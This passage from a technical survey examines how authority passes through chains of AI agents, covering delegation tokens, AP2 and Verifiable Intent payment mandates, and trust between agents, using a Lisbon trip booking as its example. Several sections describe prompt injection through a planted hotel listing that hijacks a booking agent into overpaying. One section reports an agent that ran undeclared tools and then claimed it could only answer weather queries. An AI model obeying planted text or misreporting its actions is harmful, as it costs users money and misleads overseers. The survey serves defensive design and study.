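  "act": { "sub": "C",
           "act": { "sub": "B",
                    "act": { "sub": "A" } } } }
```

RFC 8693 requires the wallet to base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and on C, the current actor. The names of the earlier actors, A and B, are for information only. The wallet can keep them for a later investigation, but they show only what the authorisation server recorded, because that server alone signs the token. They do not prove that B agreed to hire C, or that B had the permissions it passed on.

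The nested entries can record the original chain, although a server may leave them out, so Prakash (2026) overstates the problem in *AIP* by writing that token exchange leaves no record of it. Prakash also objects that each company's systems rely on their own authorisation server, which will not accept another company's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. This is more serious for the Lisbon trip, because an agent that hires a stranger for one booking has no such arrangement.

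### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a text into a short fingerprint. Anyone with the key can recompute the fingerprint, but working out the key from the fingerprint is impractical.

To issue a macaroon for the Lisbon trip, the wallet hashes an identifier with its secret key K. Each later restriction, called a caveat, goes through the same function with the previous fingerprint as the key:

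```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "Lisbon trip 417")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most $3,000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "hotels only")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "at most $1,200")
```

The wallet computes s0 and s1 and gives A the identifier, the first caveat and s1. A passes these to B. B adds the other two caveats and sends C the identifier, all three caveats and s3, but not s1 or s2. When C asks for a payment, the wallet starts from K, recomputes the whole sequence and compares the result with s3. It then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

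C can add a fourth caveat, such as a deadline, by using s3 as the key. To remove "at most $1,200", C would need s2, which B never sent. Adding "at most $5,000" would not raise C's limit, because the payment must still satisfy the earlier caveats. The subset rule therefore holds automatically, and no program has to compare two vocabularies. But B still has s1, and narrowing C's copy does not narrow B's. If B leaks its copy, a thief could spend the full $3,000.

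A macaroon has another weakness when several companies need to check it. The checker needs K, and anyone with K can also make new macaroons. This is harmless if the wallet checks its own tokens, but an airline and three hotels with copies of K could each forge permission to spend the user's money.

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, in which a private key signs and a public key checks, so an airline can check the whole token with the issuer's public key but cannot forge one. The issuer signs a first block of permissions, which includes a public key for the next block, and sends the matching private key with the token. To add a restriction, agent B signs a new block with that private key, then replaces the key with a fresh one for agent C. C can add its own block but doesn't have the key needed to rewrite B's.

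Restrictions in a Biscuit are rules written in Datalog, a logic language, so they can combine conditions, such as a price limit that applies only before a certain date. Prakash considers Biscuit the best existing format but points out that it does not define how to look up an agent's key or how to attach the token to a message in MCP or A2A, the two common agent protocols.

Tomašev and colleagues propose Delegation Capability Tokens, which would build on macaroons or Biscuits. An agent would wrap its credentials for a resource in such a token and add restrictions before passing it on. Their example is a token that only lets its holder read one project folder in Google Drive. They describe the idea briefly as a possible extension to existing protocols and, as Prakash notes, have not released an implementation.

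### How three valid caps can add up to $4,500

Suppose B does not yet have the flight prices, so it gives C, D and E a cap of $1,500 each. Each cap is below B's limit of $3,000, so all three tokens satisfy the subset rule, but together the three agents can spend $4,500.

The subset rule guarantees that each agent spends at most $3,000, but the user needs the three agents' combined spending to stay within $3,000. A single agent can also exceed the budget if its limit applies to each payment. If "at most $1,200" is read that way, C can book three hotels at $1,200 each, spending $3,600 without breaking its limit.

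Prakash's protocol writes a budget ceiling into each token, but by design the checker does not add up what an agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents, along with enforcing limits at the moment an agent acts.

B could avoid the problem by dividing the budget in advance. The caps of $1,200, $1,400 and $400 add up to $3,000, so the total stays within budget as long as the wallet counts each agent's payments. But fixed caps can block a trip that the budget would cover. If the hotel costs $1,000 and the flights cost $1,450, the wallet will refuse the flights even though the whole trip, with $400 for cars, would cost $2,850.

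A shared running total is more flexible. The wallet records what remains of the $3,000 and reserves the money for each purchase before approving it. It must handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, if $1,600 remains and C and D each ask for $1,000 at the same moment, the wallet could approve both.

A hotel can check a Biscuit token without contacting anyone, but it cannot know what the airline charged a minute earlier. To enforce a limit on total spending, somebody has to keep the total and every purchase has to pass through them, which gives up part of Biscuit's appeal. The wallet is an obvious choice for this role, but personal data has no equivalent. C may know the traveller's hotel, D the passport number and E the phone number, each for a good reason, and no service tracks how much they could reveal by combining what they know.

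### Three designs from 2026

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol is one of several recent attempts to narrow authority at each handover in practice. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of signed identity cards, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) keeps all delegations in one central graph.

| Design | Where the limits are | Delegation between companies | Shared spending total | Evidence |
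|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | Signed blocks in a token | Yes | No, only a ceiling per token | Working code, timings, scripted attacks |
| InterSAGE | Signed identity cards | No, only sessions with shared permissions | Not specified | No tests yet |
| Compositional framework | Links in a central graph | Only under one common authority | Not specified | Proofs and timings on artificial data |

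The Agent Identity Protocol uses Biscuit for chains. The user's system signs a first block with the permissions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a maximum number of handovers, which is three by default. Each agent that delegates adds a block that names the next agent and states the purpose, and signs it with its own key. The Lisbon chain needs two such blocks, one for A's handover to B and one for B's to C.

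The checks take very little time. In Prakash's measurements, verifying a chain of five handovers took less than a millisecond, and the token stayed under 2.5 kilobytes. In ten runs with agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 2.75 seconds, the protocol accounted for 2.35 milliseconds. Prakash ran everything on one machine, so these figures exclude network delays between companies.

Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and the protocol rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four kinds but missed an excessive number of handovers and a handover with no stated purpose. Repeating a scripted attack mostly shows that the software is consistent, so the test was narrower than the number 600 suggests. Each attack also broke one of the protocol's own rules, whereas a hijacked C could book the nightclub room for $1,150 without breaking any. Prakash places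 such misuse outside the protocol's scope. The purpose field only has to contain some text, so a dishonest agent can enter a false purpose.

In InterSAGE, a registry signs a card that sets the most an agent may ever do. A parent agent can obtain a card for a child with a subset of its own permissions and an expiry no later than its own. A request can lower the limit on further handovers but cannot raise it. However, parent and child must belong to the same tenant, roughly the same customer organisation. A and B belong to different companies, so A cannot delegate to B in this way. Instead, they open a session with the permissions

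S(session) = S(policy) ∩ S(A) ∩ S(B)

where S(policy) is what B's own rules allow A to do. Taken literally, this is an awkward way to hire a specialist. A hires B partly for access that A lacks, and the intersection removes that access from the session. The formula has another drawback further down the chain. When B opens a session with C, it takes in the whole of B's card and has no term for the limits that A set, so the Lisbon budget would have to travel some other way. Zou and colleagues present their paper as a statement of the architecture and leave formal verification, performance measurements and attack tests to later work.

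Ibrahim and Li extend an organisation's existing access rules to agents. An agent may open a document only if it has an active session in the right project or department and an unbroken chain of delegations leads back to a person who may open the document. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a region, which the system checks again at every request. By contrast, the contents of an OAuth token don't change after the server issues it.

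Ibrahim and Li also describe delegations that several people must approve and delegations with a depth limit K. With K = 0 an agent may not delegate further. With K = 1 it may delegate one level down, so B could hire C, D and E, but those three could not hire anyone else. Ibrahim and Li only sketch how to build this, and they leave each organisation to define what counts as a narrower permission.

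The proof shows that every agent with access has a valid chain of delegation leading back to some person with that access, but that person may not be the one whose task the agent is doing. If Alice and Bob have both delegated to the same agent, an instruction planted in Alice's documents might make it open Bob's. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Giving each customer a separate copy of the agent, with its own identity, would prevent this.

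Ibrahim and Li timed their system on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,000 users and nearly 800,000 recorded relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, but some checks were much slower, which made the average up to 2.2 times as long as without agents. The design relies on one central authority that all the agents can reach. An employer can provide one for its staff, but the companies behind the Lisbon agents would first have to agree on one.

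### Proof at the third or fourth hop

Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no deployed protocol can cryptographically prove who authorised an agent's action at the third or fourth handover. Prakash's protocol, which appeared a month earlier, has public code that can verify a chain of five handovers.

Most of the contradiction disappears because Otsuka and colleagues limit their claim to what is "deployed". Prakash had not run the protocol with real users or across separate companies, and in the O'Reilly article, a developer of the protocol acknowledges that no approach of this kind has reached mainstream adoption. Otsuka and colleagues are right about the services people can use, but their claim would be wrong about what cryptography can do.

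Part of their objection would remain even if every travel company adopted the protocol, because they ask for proof that a particular person authorised a particular action. In Prakash's example, the chain of signatures begins with a key that belongs to the user's system, so it cannot show who was using that system. The signatures also show that C may book a hotel for up to $1,200, but not that anyone approved the hotel C chose. A payment mandate for one exact purchase can narrow that gap.

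### Taking authority back

The simplest way to withdraw authority is to let it expire. Prakash recommends tokens that last less than an hour and leaves a full revocation system for a later version. If an attacker takes over C ten minutes after C receives a one-hour token, the wallet will keep accepting C's requests for another fifty minutes. Short lifetimes are also inconvenient for long errands, such as watching air fares for three weeks, because something with longer-lasting authority has to keep issuing new tokens.

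Revocation cancels a token before it expires, but only if the service checking it receives the update. In InterSAGE, revoking a parent's card also invalidates the cards of all its descendants. Services that cache cards could miss the change, so Zou and colleagues suggest sending them notifications. In Ibrahim and Li's system, deleting the link between B and C is enough, because the next check won't find a complete chain. Both methods require contact with a central service, which offline tokens don't need.

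Revocation is less predictable with OAuth token exchange. RFC 8693 does not require that revoking a token also cancel the tokens issued in exchange for it, so the result depends on the implementation. A user who withdraws A's access may therefore leave C with a working token.

Revocation also cannot undo what an agent has already done. If the user cuts off B after D has bought the flights but before C has booked the room, the user has flights to Lisbon but no room. An emergency stop for a travel agent should therefore give the user a list of completed purchases and their cancellation deadlines.

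### Restrictions that the checker cannot interpret

A signature can guarantee that the words "refundable rates only" reach the wallet unchanged. To enforce that restriction, the wallet also needs the hotel's cancellation terms in a form it can process. If the hotel sends only its name and the price, the wallet has nothing to compare with the restriction.

When a checker does not understand a restriction, it has to either refuse the payment or ignore the restriction. Prakash requires refusal when a token contains rules too complex for the checker. Under the general standard for JSON Web Tokens, a format that many OAuth systems use, however, software should ignore any claim it does not understand unless the application has its own rule. This makes it easier to add new features, but if an agent adds "refundable only" to such a token, the restriction may have no effect.

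Refusal is safer for the user but loses the merchant a sale. A hotel that does the checking therefore has a reason to accept a token it only partly understands, yet Prakash's protocol assumes that the checker is honest. The wallet is better placed to refuse, since it does not lose a booking by doing so.

Some of the user's wishes cannot become restrictions, because no service can check them at the time of booking. B can instruct C to book a quiet hotel room, but C will still be authorized to book any noisy one in Lisbon that fits the budget.

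## How a user's approval is recorded and checked at payment

A user's instruction can fail to pass from one company to another even when the user has only one agent. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the user disputes the charge. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task the user set.

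The shop may have followed its own rules. The user could have given the agent OAuth access to the shopping account weeks earlier, and that access still permits purchases. The instruction not to buy applies only to today's task, and the agent's provider never passes it on, so the shop accepts the valid token and sends the shirt.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and give no other agent the power to buy. The user would approve the limits, the provider would sign them, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. Every company would record the same random reference number for the task. The provider would also keep the user's original words, so an investigator could tell whether the provider had translated the request badly or the agent had broken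 a correctly stated limit.

A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents of this kind to record their actions in real time. But as Luitel points out, it would not expressly require records that connect across different companies' systems.

### The five roles in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides part of what Luitel asks for. The payments company Eco dates version 0.2 to April 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. In late July, Lumar, a company that analyses websites, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by third parties.

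AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. Suppose for now that the user hires C, the hotel agent from the Lisbon trip, directly.

| Role | In Lisbon | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | C | Finds a room, puts the order together and buys it |
| Credential provider | The wallet that holds the user's card | Checks that C may pay, then releases a payment token |
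| Merchant | The hotel | Signs the order and checks that C may buy it |
| Merchant payment processor | The hotel's payment company | Checks that the token fits the order and processes the payment |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen on the user's phone | Shows the user what C proposes and obtains consent |

One company can fill several of these roles. C's provider could also run the confirmation screen and the wallet, for example.

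The wallet, the hotel and the payment company may all use language models to communicate, but the trusted surface must not. Every check also has to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. These rules exist because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection. It therefore treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

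A hijacked agent that controlled the confirmation screen could show the user an $800 room while collecting a signature for a $1,190 one. The separate screen prevents this, but C still drafts the text shown on it. If C has lost the user's request for a refundable rate, the screen will accurately show C's list of limits, which does not mention refunds, and the user has to notice the omission.

### What the user signs

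AP2 uses two mandates. The Checkout Mandate is for the hotel and covers what C may buy. The Payment Mandate is for the wallet, the payment company and sometimes the card network, and covers what C may pay.

Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one exact purchase, such as a particular room for $1,190. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may choose. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open Checkout Mandate can list acceptable products and merchants. An open Payment Mandate can restrict the amount, payee, card and payment date, among other things, and can allow repeated purchases within a total budget.

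Before anyone can close a mandate, the hotel has to sign the order. A hash function then turns the signed order into a short fingerprint, and both closed mandates contain it:

```
H = hash(order signed by the hotel)

Checkout Mandate:   checkout_hash  = H
Payment Mandate:    transaction_id = H
```

The fingerprint changes if anything in the order changes, so a thief who copies the Payment Mandate can't use it to pay for a different order. The fingerprint also lets the wallet tie the payment to an order without seeing the whole order. The designers require the hotel's signature to include some randomness so that a company can't work out what was ordered by hashing likely orders until one matches.

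AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two sources for the user's signature. In the first, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface then signs each mandate with the user's key. In the second, the agent's provider shows the user its own confirmation screen and signs with the provider's key.

The second method is simpler because the user needs no credential. But every hotel and wallet must decide which providers to trust, and a small company that runs a good hotel agent may not be on their lists. The evidence is also weaker if the user blames the provider. In the shirt case, the company whose agent made the purchase would also supply the proof that the user agreed to it. AP2 requires providers to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key, but a shop cannot directly check whether they do.

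### Buying with the user present or absent

When the user is present, C finds a room and the hotel signs the order. C drafts two closed mandates, a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and passes them to the trusted surface, where the user reads the details and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint scan. C sends the signed Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for that purchase. C then sends the hotel the token and the Checkout Mandate. The hotel compares the Checkout Mandate with its current order, and its payment company checks that the payment belongs to that order. Both send back signed receipts.

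ChatGPT Wallet similarly asks the user to approve every purchase. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout could often serve the same purpose, since the user sees and approves the exact order.

The protocol is more useful when the user is absent, for example when C has to wait for a price to fall:

1. C drafts open mandates that contain the limits and C's own public key.
2. The user reads the limits on the trusted surface, approves them and leaves.
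3. C finds a room, and the hotel signs the order.
4. C writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its private key.
5. C gives the wallet the open and closed Payment Mandates, and the wallet returns a token if the payment is within the limits.
6. C gives the hotel the token and both Checkout Mandates. The hotel checks the order against the limits before it takes the payment.

C's public key ties the open mandates to C, so someone who steals them can't close them without C's private key. This does not help if planted text hijacks C, because C can still use its private key.

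C shows each company only the limits that matter to the purchase. If the user approved ten hotels, C can reveal only the name of the one it is booking, so that hotel does not learn which competitors the user considered. A dishonest agent can't exploit this by hiding all ten names, because the check fails unless the hotel's own name is revealed.

AP2 also requires a checker to treat any limit it can't interpret as failed. The checker can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact purchase. The hotel may also ask to bring the user back if the request is too vague to match to a particular product, although a hotel selling an overpriced room has little reason to do so.

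Version 0.2 has no standard limit for cancellation terms. Developers can add one if they specify how to evaluate it, and the hotel could supply the information needed to check it. In the documentation's sample order, the merchant signs a return policy along with the product and price. A hotel could sign its cancellation policy the same way, and a user who was present could read it before approving.

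### What AP2 would change in the shirt case

An AP2 merchant must receive a suitable Checkout Mandate before it completes an agent's order. A user who only wanted to look at shirts would not have signed one, so the merchant would refuse the sale. But if the merchant doesn't ask for a mandate and accepts the old OAuth token and the card saved in the user's account, AP2 plays no part in the purchase.

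Suppose the user had also signed an open mandate the previous week for any of several shirts under $30. If it had not expired, the agent could use it today despite the new instruction. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The mandates contain limits and purchases but not the user's conversation with the agent. The designers wanted to keep users' prompts private, which seems sensible, since a shop doesn't need to read everything a customer tells an assistant. But the words "do not buy" would still exist only in the provider's records, and an investigator would need those records to find out whether the user had changed their mind or the agent had misunderstood.

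For a purchase that did go through AP2, the investigator could use the fingerprint to match the two mandates and their receipts. Together they would show what the user or agent signed and what the shop offered. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep these documents, how anyone can retrieve them, or who pays for a mistake.

### An $800 room for $1,190

Suppose the user signs open mandates that let C spend up to $1,200 at any of several Lisbon hotels. A sentence planted in one hotel's listing hijacks C, which books a room there for $1,190. An equally good room nearby costs $800.

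Every check passes even though the user has overpaid by $390. The wallet confirms that C's key is the one in the open mandate and that $1,190 is below the limit. The hotel is on the approved list, and its order has the right fingerprint. The payment company confirms that the token belongs to that order.

The companies carried out exactly what the signed mandates allowed, so the purchase has execution integrity, but it lacks decision integrity because C chose the room for the hotel's benefit. Debi and colleagues found the same gap when they red-teamed AP2 with a planted product description.

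AP2's designers anticipated this attack, which they call manipulated discovery. They respond that the merchant's signature protects the offer from tampering and that the limits keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded". The signature prevents the hotel from later denying that it offered that room at that price, but it doesn't guarantee that the price was fair or the description true.

The bound itself is easy to calculate. If *M* is the most that C may pay, *p* is the price and *v* is what the room is worth to the user, then

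loss = *p* − *v* ≤ *M* − *v*

With a limit of $1,200 and a room worth $800, the user can lose at most $400, and C's booking came within $10 of that. If the room were unusable and the hotel refused a refund, *v* would be zero and the user could lose nearly all of the $1,200.

This is still much better than giving C a card number with no limit, because the protocol would stop C from spending $5,000 on the room. Its designers never promised that C would choose well. But a higher limit protects the user less, and a user who doesn't know Lisbon's prices will probably set a high one. A limit of $850 would cut the possible overpayment for this room to $50, but to choose that figure the user would need to know that $800 was a fair price, which is part of what C was supposed to find out. If the cheapest refundable room cost $900, the lower limit would also block a good booking.

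The user could instead approve particular rooms. An open Checkout Mandate can list product codes, so a hijacked C could not book anything else. This protects against a bad hotel but requires the user to do much of the searching. The list does not include prices, so C could still buy an approved room at an inflated rate, up to the payment limit.

Being present to approve the order might not help the user much either. The confirmation screen would show the hotel's name and the $1,190 price, but not the $800 room that C passed over. Neither mandate records what else was available.

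### How firm is the bound?

The calculation also holds only if C uses its open mandates once. If C used them twice, for two rooms at $1,190 each, it would spend $2,380 without either payment exceeding the limit.

AP2 prohibits a shopping agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The agent's language model must not be able to alter those receipts. Therefore, if text planted in a hotel listing causes the model to attempt a second booking, the ordinary code around the model should refuse to sign it.

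A dishonest operator could remove that code. The wallet, the card network or the payment company may reject a second purchase, but version 0.2 does not require them to. To guarantee the $1,200 limit, a wallet has to keep its own record of which mandates C has used. AP2's claim that the loss is "strictly" bounded is correct if the wallet keeps this record, but too strong if it doesn't.

Permission for repeated purchases needs similar bookkeeping. AP2's budget limit allows a payment only if the sum of that payment and all earlier ones under the same mandate is within the budget, so some party has to keep a record of the earlier payments. B had the same problem when it gave three agents separate caps.

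### What happens when B hires C

In the full Lisbon chain, the user hires A, which hires B, which hires C. Under AP2, one shopping agent could in principle pass its mandates to another, but the current specification does not cover this. The companies in the chain would have to agree on their own arrangement.

Keeping A as the shopping agent would probably be safest. C would recommend a room, B would pass the recommendation on, and A would obtain the order from the hotel and sign the closed mandates. C could not spend anything, and A could compare the room with other offers before signing. But B and C would not appear in the payment records. If C had chosen the room because of a secret commission, the mandates would show only that A bought it.

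The user could instead sign open mandates that contain C's key. B would then have to hire C before the user left, because the confirmation screen would need C's key. A user who has never heard of C would be approving it directly, and the mandates would no longer show that A and B had arranged the booking.

A should not lend its private key to C, because the wallet could then no longer distinguish A's purchases from C's, and C could use any other mandate tied to that key.

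A better solution may come from the credential format that AP2 uses. Oliver (2026), in *Delegate SD-JWT*, a draft from Google for the internet's standards body, describes a credential that one holder can pass to another several times. Applied to the Lisbon trip, it would work like this:

```
User signs:  at most $3,000, for A's key
A signs:     hotel, flights and car, for B's key
B signs:     at most $1,200, hotels only, for C's key
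C signs:     this room, $1,190
```

The wallet would start with the user's signature and follow the chain of keys down to C's. AP2's rules for checking mandates already require the final purchase to satisfy the limits in every open mandate in the chain, so B could narrow C's authority but not widen it, as with macaroon and Biscuit authorization tokens.

Even with this format, a wallet would need a rule on whether to accept an agent that the user has never approved, and B's $1,200 cap and the other agents' caps would need a shared total. The draft lets the user restrict further delegation, but AP2 would have to define how a mandate expresses such a restriction and require checkers to enforce it.

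Withdrawing permission would also be difficult. Oliver points out that an individual holder, unlike a large issuer, can't easily tell every checker that a credential is no longer valid. Giving credentials short expiry times reduces the problem. Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and this one was due to expire on 23 October 2026.

Even if AP2 adopted this format in full, the chain would prove only that each agent had permission to hire the next and that C had permission to book. It would add two valid signatures, but the $390 overpayment would still pass the checks.

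### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a similar open-source specification, which Mastercard developed with Google. The draft, version 0.1, has up to three layers of signed credentials. Mastercard intends it to work with other payment networks too.

In the first layer, a credential provider, such as the user's bank, issues a credential that lasts about a year and identifies the key on the user's device. The user signs the second layer, which either approves an exact purchase or sets limits for an agent to work within. Approval of an exact purchase lasts about 15 minutes, and the agent only forwards it. Limits can last from 24 hours to 30 days.

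The agent signs a third layer only when it acts within such limits. This layer has two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant, and as in AP2, they contain matching fingerprints of the order. Both parts expire after about five minutes. The second layer can last up to a month, which suits a user waiting for a cheaper fare but also gives someone who hijacks the agent that long to use it.

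According to Mastercard, software can enforce a user's wishes about the amount, payee and merchant by checking them when the agent buys, but product names, brands, colours and sizes only provide context. A description such as "quiet room" would presumably also serve only as context.

The chain in this design runs from the credential provider to the user and then to one agent. The user's limits on the order and on the payment must both name the same agent key. In the Lisbon example, that key could be A's or C's, but the overview describes no way for B to pass authority to C.

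Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. Lumar dates AP2's donation to April 2026. Two of the alliance's technical groups, one on authentication for agents and the other on payments, will continue work on AP2.

Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, considers the two designs complementary. He says AP2 standardises how companies define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of it. They overlap more than this suggests, since both include signed limits, agent keys and links between an order and its payment. This overlap is a good reason to develop them in one place.

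Kaushik is particularly concerned that separate protocols would represent consent and limits differently. For a chain of agents, this could be as serious as a missing signature. If A's mandate permits "refundable" rooms and the hotel's system uses that word for rooms that give only a credit note, the wallet cannot determine from a valid signature which meaning the user intended. Kaushik discusses agents that buy for a user but does not describe one agent handing its mandate to another.

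### EMVCo's shared record of intent

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, is working on permissions that last for more than one purchase. On 1 September 2026, it published a draft framework for "Intent Services" and invited comments until the end of the month (EMVCo, 2026). These services would let payment companies register a user's instructions, look them up and update them before, during and after a purchase.

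PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the first three purchases cost $70 each, a fourth of $100 would exceed the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. The fourth shop can't tell this from its own order, so it or the bank needs access to a record of the other three purchases.

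Such a service could also keep a shared running total of spending against the Lisbon budget. If D pays for the flights with one bank's card and C pays for the hotel with another's, neither bank can calculate the total from its own records. However, the service would also collect sensitive information about what people plan to buy.

EMVCo presents this as an addition to signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent. The proposal covers card payments, and its announcement does not explain how several agents would share one user's permission. EMVCo says it may later add ways to identify the agent in a transaction and to signal that an agent was acting for the customer. Identifying one agent would not identify the whole chain, so the hotel might learn about C without learning about A or B.

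### Visa's checks on agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on the agent that contacts a merchant. According to American Banker's *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI*, it helps merchants distinguish trusted agents from rogue ones. If C contacted the hotel, the protocol could help the hotel decide whether to deal with C, but recognising C would not show that B had permission to hire it.

According to developer documentation from Nevermined, a company that provides payment tools for agents, some Visa payments require approval data tied to the spending limit, duration and merchant details that the cardholder saw when authorising the agent. Visa rejects attempts to reuse that data for another delegation. Nevermined's software can't create the approval itself, because the cardholder has to complete a step in a browser.

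Under an arrangement like this, A could not split its approval for the whole trip into separate ones for C, D and E. If each of those agents needed its own permission to pay, the user would have to return to the browser three times.

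## What can be known about an agent one never deals with

Mandates and approval data can show that an agent had permission to pay. In the Lisbon chain, A also has to decide whether to accept a hotel that C chose, although A never exchanges a message with C and knows of it only through B. There is a tempting argument for accepting it:

1. A has good reason to trust B.
2. B has good reason to trust C.
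3. Therefore, A has good reason to trust C.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false.

### Why B's trust in C is not enough for A

Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007) uses Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as one party's estimate of how likely another is to do something that the first party's welfare depends on. The estimate is always about a particular task. In Jøsang's example, Alice trusts Bob with childcare and Bob trusts Eric with car repairs, but Alice has no reason yet to trust Eric with either. Similarly, B may have hired C a hundred times to book airport hotels and still not know whether C can find a quiet room or get a refund, because nobody asked for either.

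The argument improves if we specify in the first premise what A trusts B to do. Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, or trust in someone's ability to do a job, from referral trust, or trust in their ability to recommend someone for it. According to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a chain of trust is valid only if its last link is functional trust and every earlier link is referral trust. A must therefore trust B to recommend hotel-booking agents, and B must trust C to book hotels.

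Even a valid chain gets weaker as it gets longer. Subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain opinions, writes an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty (b, d, u), which add up to 1. If x is A's opinion of B's recommendations and y is B's opinion of C's bookings, then A's opinion of C is

(x_b · y_b,  x_b · y_d,  x_d + x_u + x_b · y_u)

Suppose x is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and y is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). A's opinion of C is then (0.72, 0.04, 0.24), with less belief than B has in C and almost five times the uncertainty. A's doubts about B become uncertainty about C rather than disbelief, which is sensible because a poor judge of hotel agents sometimes names a good one. If there were another recommender as good as B between A and C, belief would fall to 0.576.

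The formula treats B's opinion of C as reliable, but B may have chosen C because C pays it a commission. B may also judge badly, for example by counting a booking as a success whenever the traveller doesn't complain, even if they slept poorly.

Even if B is honest and right about C, A's user can still get a bad deal. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) imagines that Bob gets excellent service at Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice. Carol treated Bob well because she wanted to go out with him, and Alice gets worse service. Similarly, C might favour B because, for example, B's corporate customers bring in two hundred bookings a month.

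B may also hide that it hired C. Tomašev and colleagues note that an intermediary may not want its client to know its supplier. One obvious reason is that A could go straight to C next time. This secrecy would be dangerous if trust passed down the chain automatically. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argue that B could then add to the things A trusts without A's consent or even its knowledge. A might end up trusting an agent it had itself identified as a fraud.

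Reliance, unlike trust, passes down the chain. A relies on C for the room whether or not it has heard of C. But Christianson points out that a party who can check the result can rely on someone without trusting them. If A can ask the hotel to confirm the reservation, it doesn't need to judge whether C is honest about it. A needs to trust C only for what it cannot check, so it should first find out how much evidence about C it can get.

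### What an agent says about itself

The easiest evidence to obtain is C's A2A agent card, the public file in which C's operator describes the agent. According to specification.website, a card must contain a name, a description, a version, addresses, technical capabilities and a list of skills. It has no required field for past results.

An operator may sign the card. According to the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, a signature ties the card's contents to a key the client already trusts, so the client can detect a card that someone has altered or swapped. The signature is still useful when B gets the card from a registry or a stored copy. But an operator can sign exaggerated claims, so a signature doesn't show that the card is accurate.

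Choosing an agent by such claims can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, including three mediocre ones that claimed to be much better than they were. Picking the agent with the highest claim sent every job to these three and gave an average quality of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for picking at random.

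This result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Trusting the claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mostly those where at least 30 percent of the agents exaggerated substantially. In a small test with real Claude models, following the claims also did worse, with an average score of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for choosing at random.

Prakash proposes labelling each claim by its source: the agent itself, the system that observed it at work, an outside certifier or a public benchmark. In the simulation, choosing by certified quality raised the average to 0.95, but the certifier knew every agent's true quality, so 0.95 is the most certification could achieve. In the test with real models, choosing by certified quality scored 9.30, the same as choosing at random.

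An outside tester can at least compare an agent's card with its behaviour. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that reads the card and writes test requests from it. For a weather agent, some requests fall within the declared skill, such as asking for the current weather in Paris, and others fall clearly outside it, such as asking to schedule a meeting. The most revealing requests are near misses, such as asking how much snow Boston had last winter when the card offers only current conditions.

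A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. It halves the score for a reply if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused. If the agent used a tool that its card doesn't cover, even once, the agent's whole trust score drops to zero.

Red Hat describes an agent that refused an unsuitable request with "I can only help with weather-related queries" after running undeclared tools. Another answered a question about today's weather in Tokyo from general knowledge of the climate instead of looking it up. A hotel agent that answered without checking might quote last year's price for a room that is no longer available.

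B can reliably detect either fault only from C's internal records, which it will rarely have because another company runs C. Without them, B can judge only C's words, and the polite refusal earns a high score. Red Hat also acknowledges that the scoring model may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and that a dishonest agent could write replies designed to score well. Each test is a single exchange, whereas the hidden share purchase that Unit 42 demonstrated took several turns.

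AgentTrust checks whether an agent keeps to its declared job, not whether it does that job in the customer's interest. If C books only Lisbon hotels but always picks the hotel that pays C's operator, C could still get a perfect score.

### What other customers say

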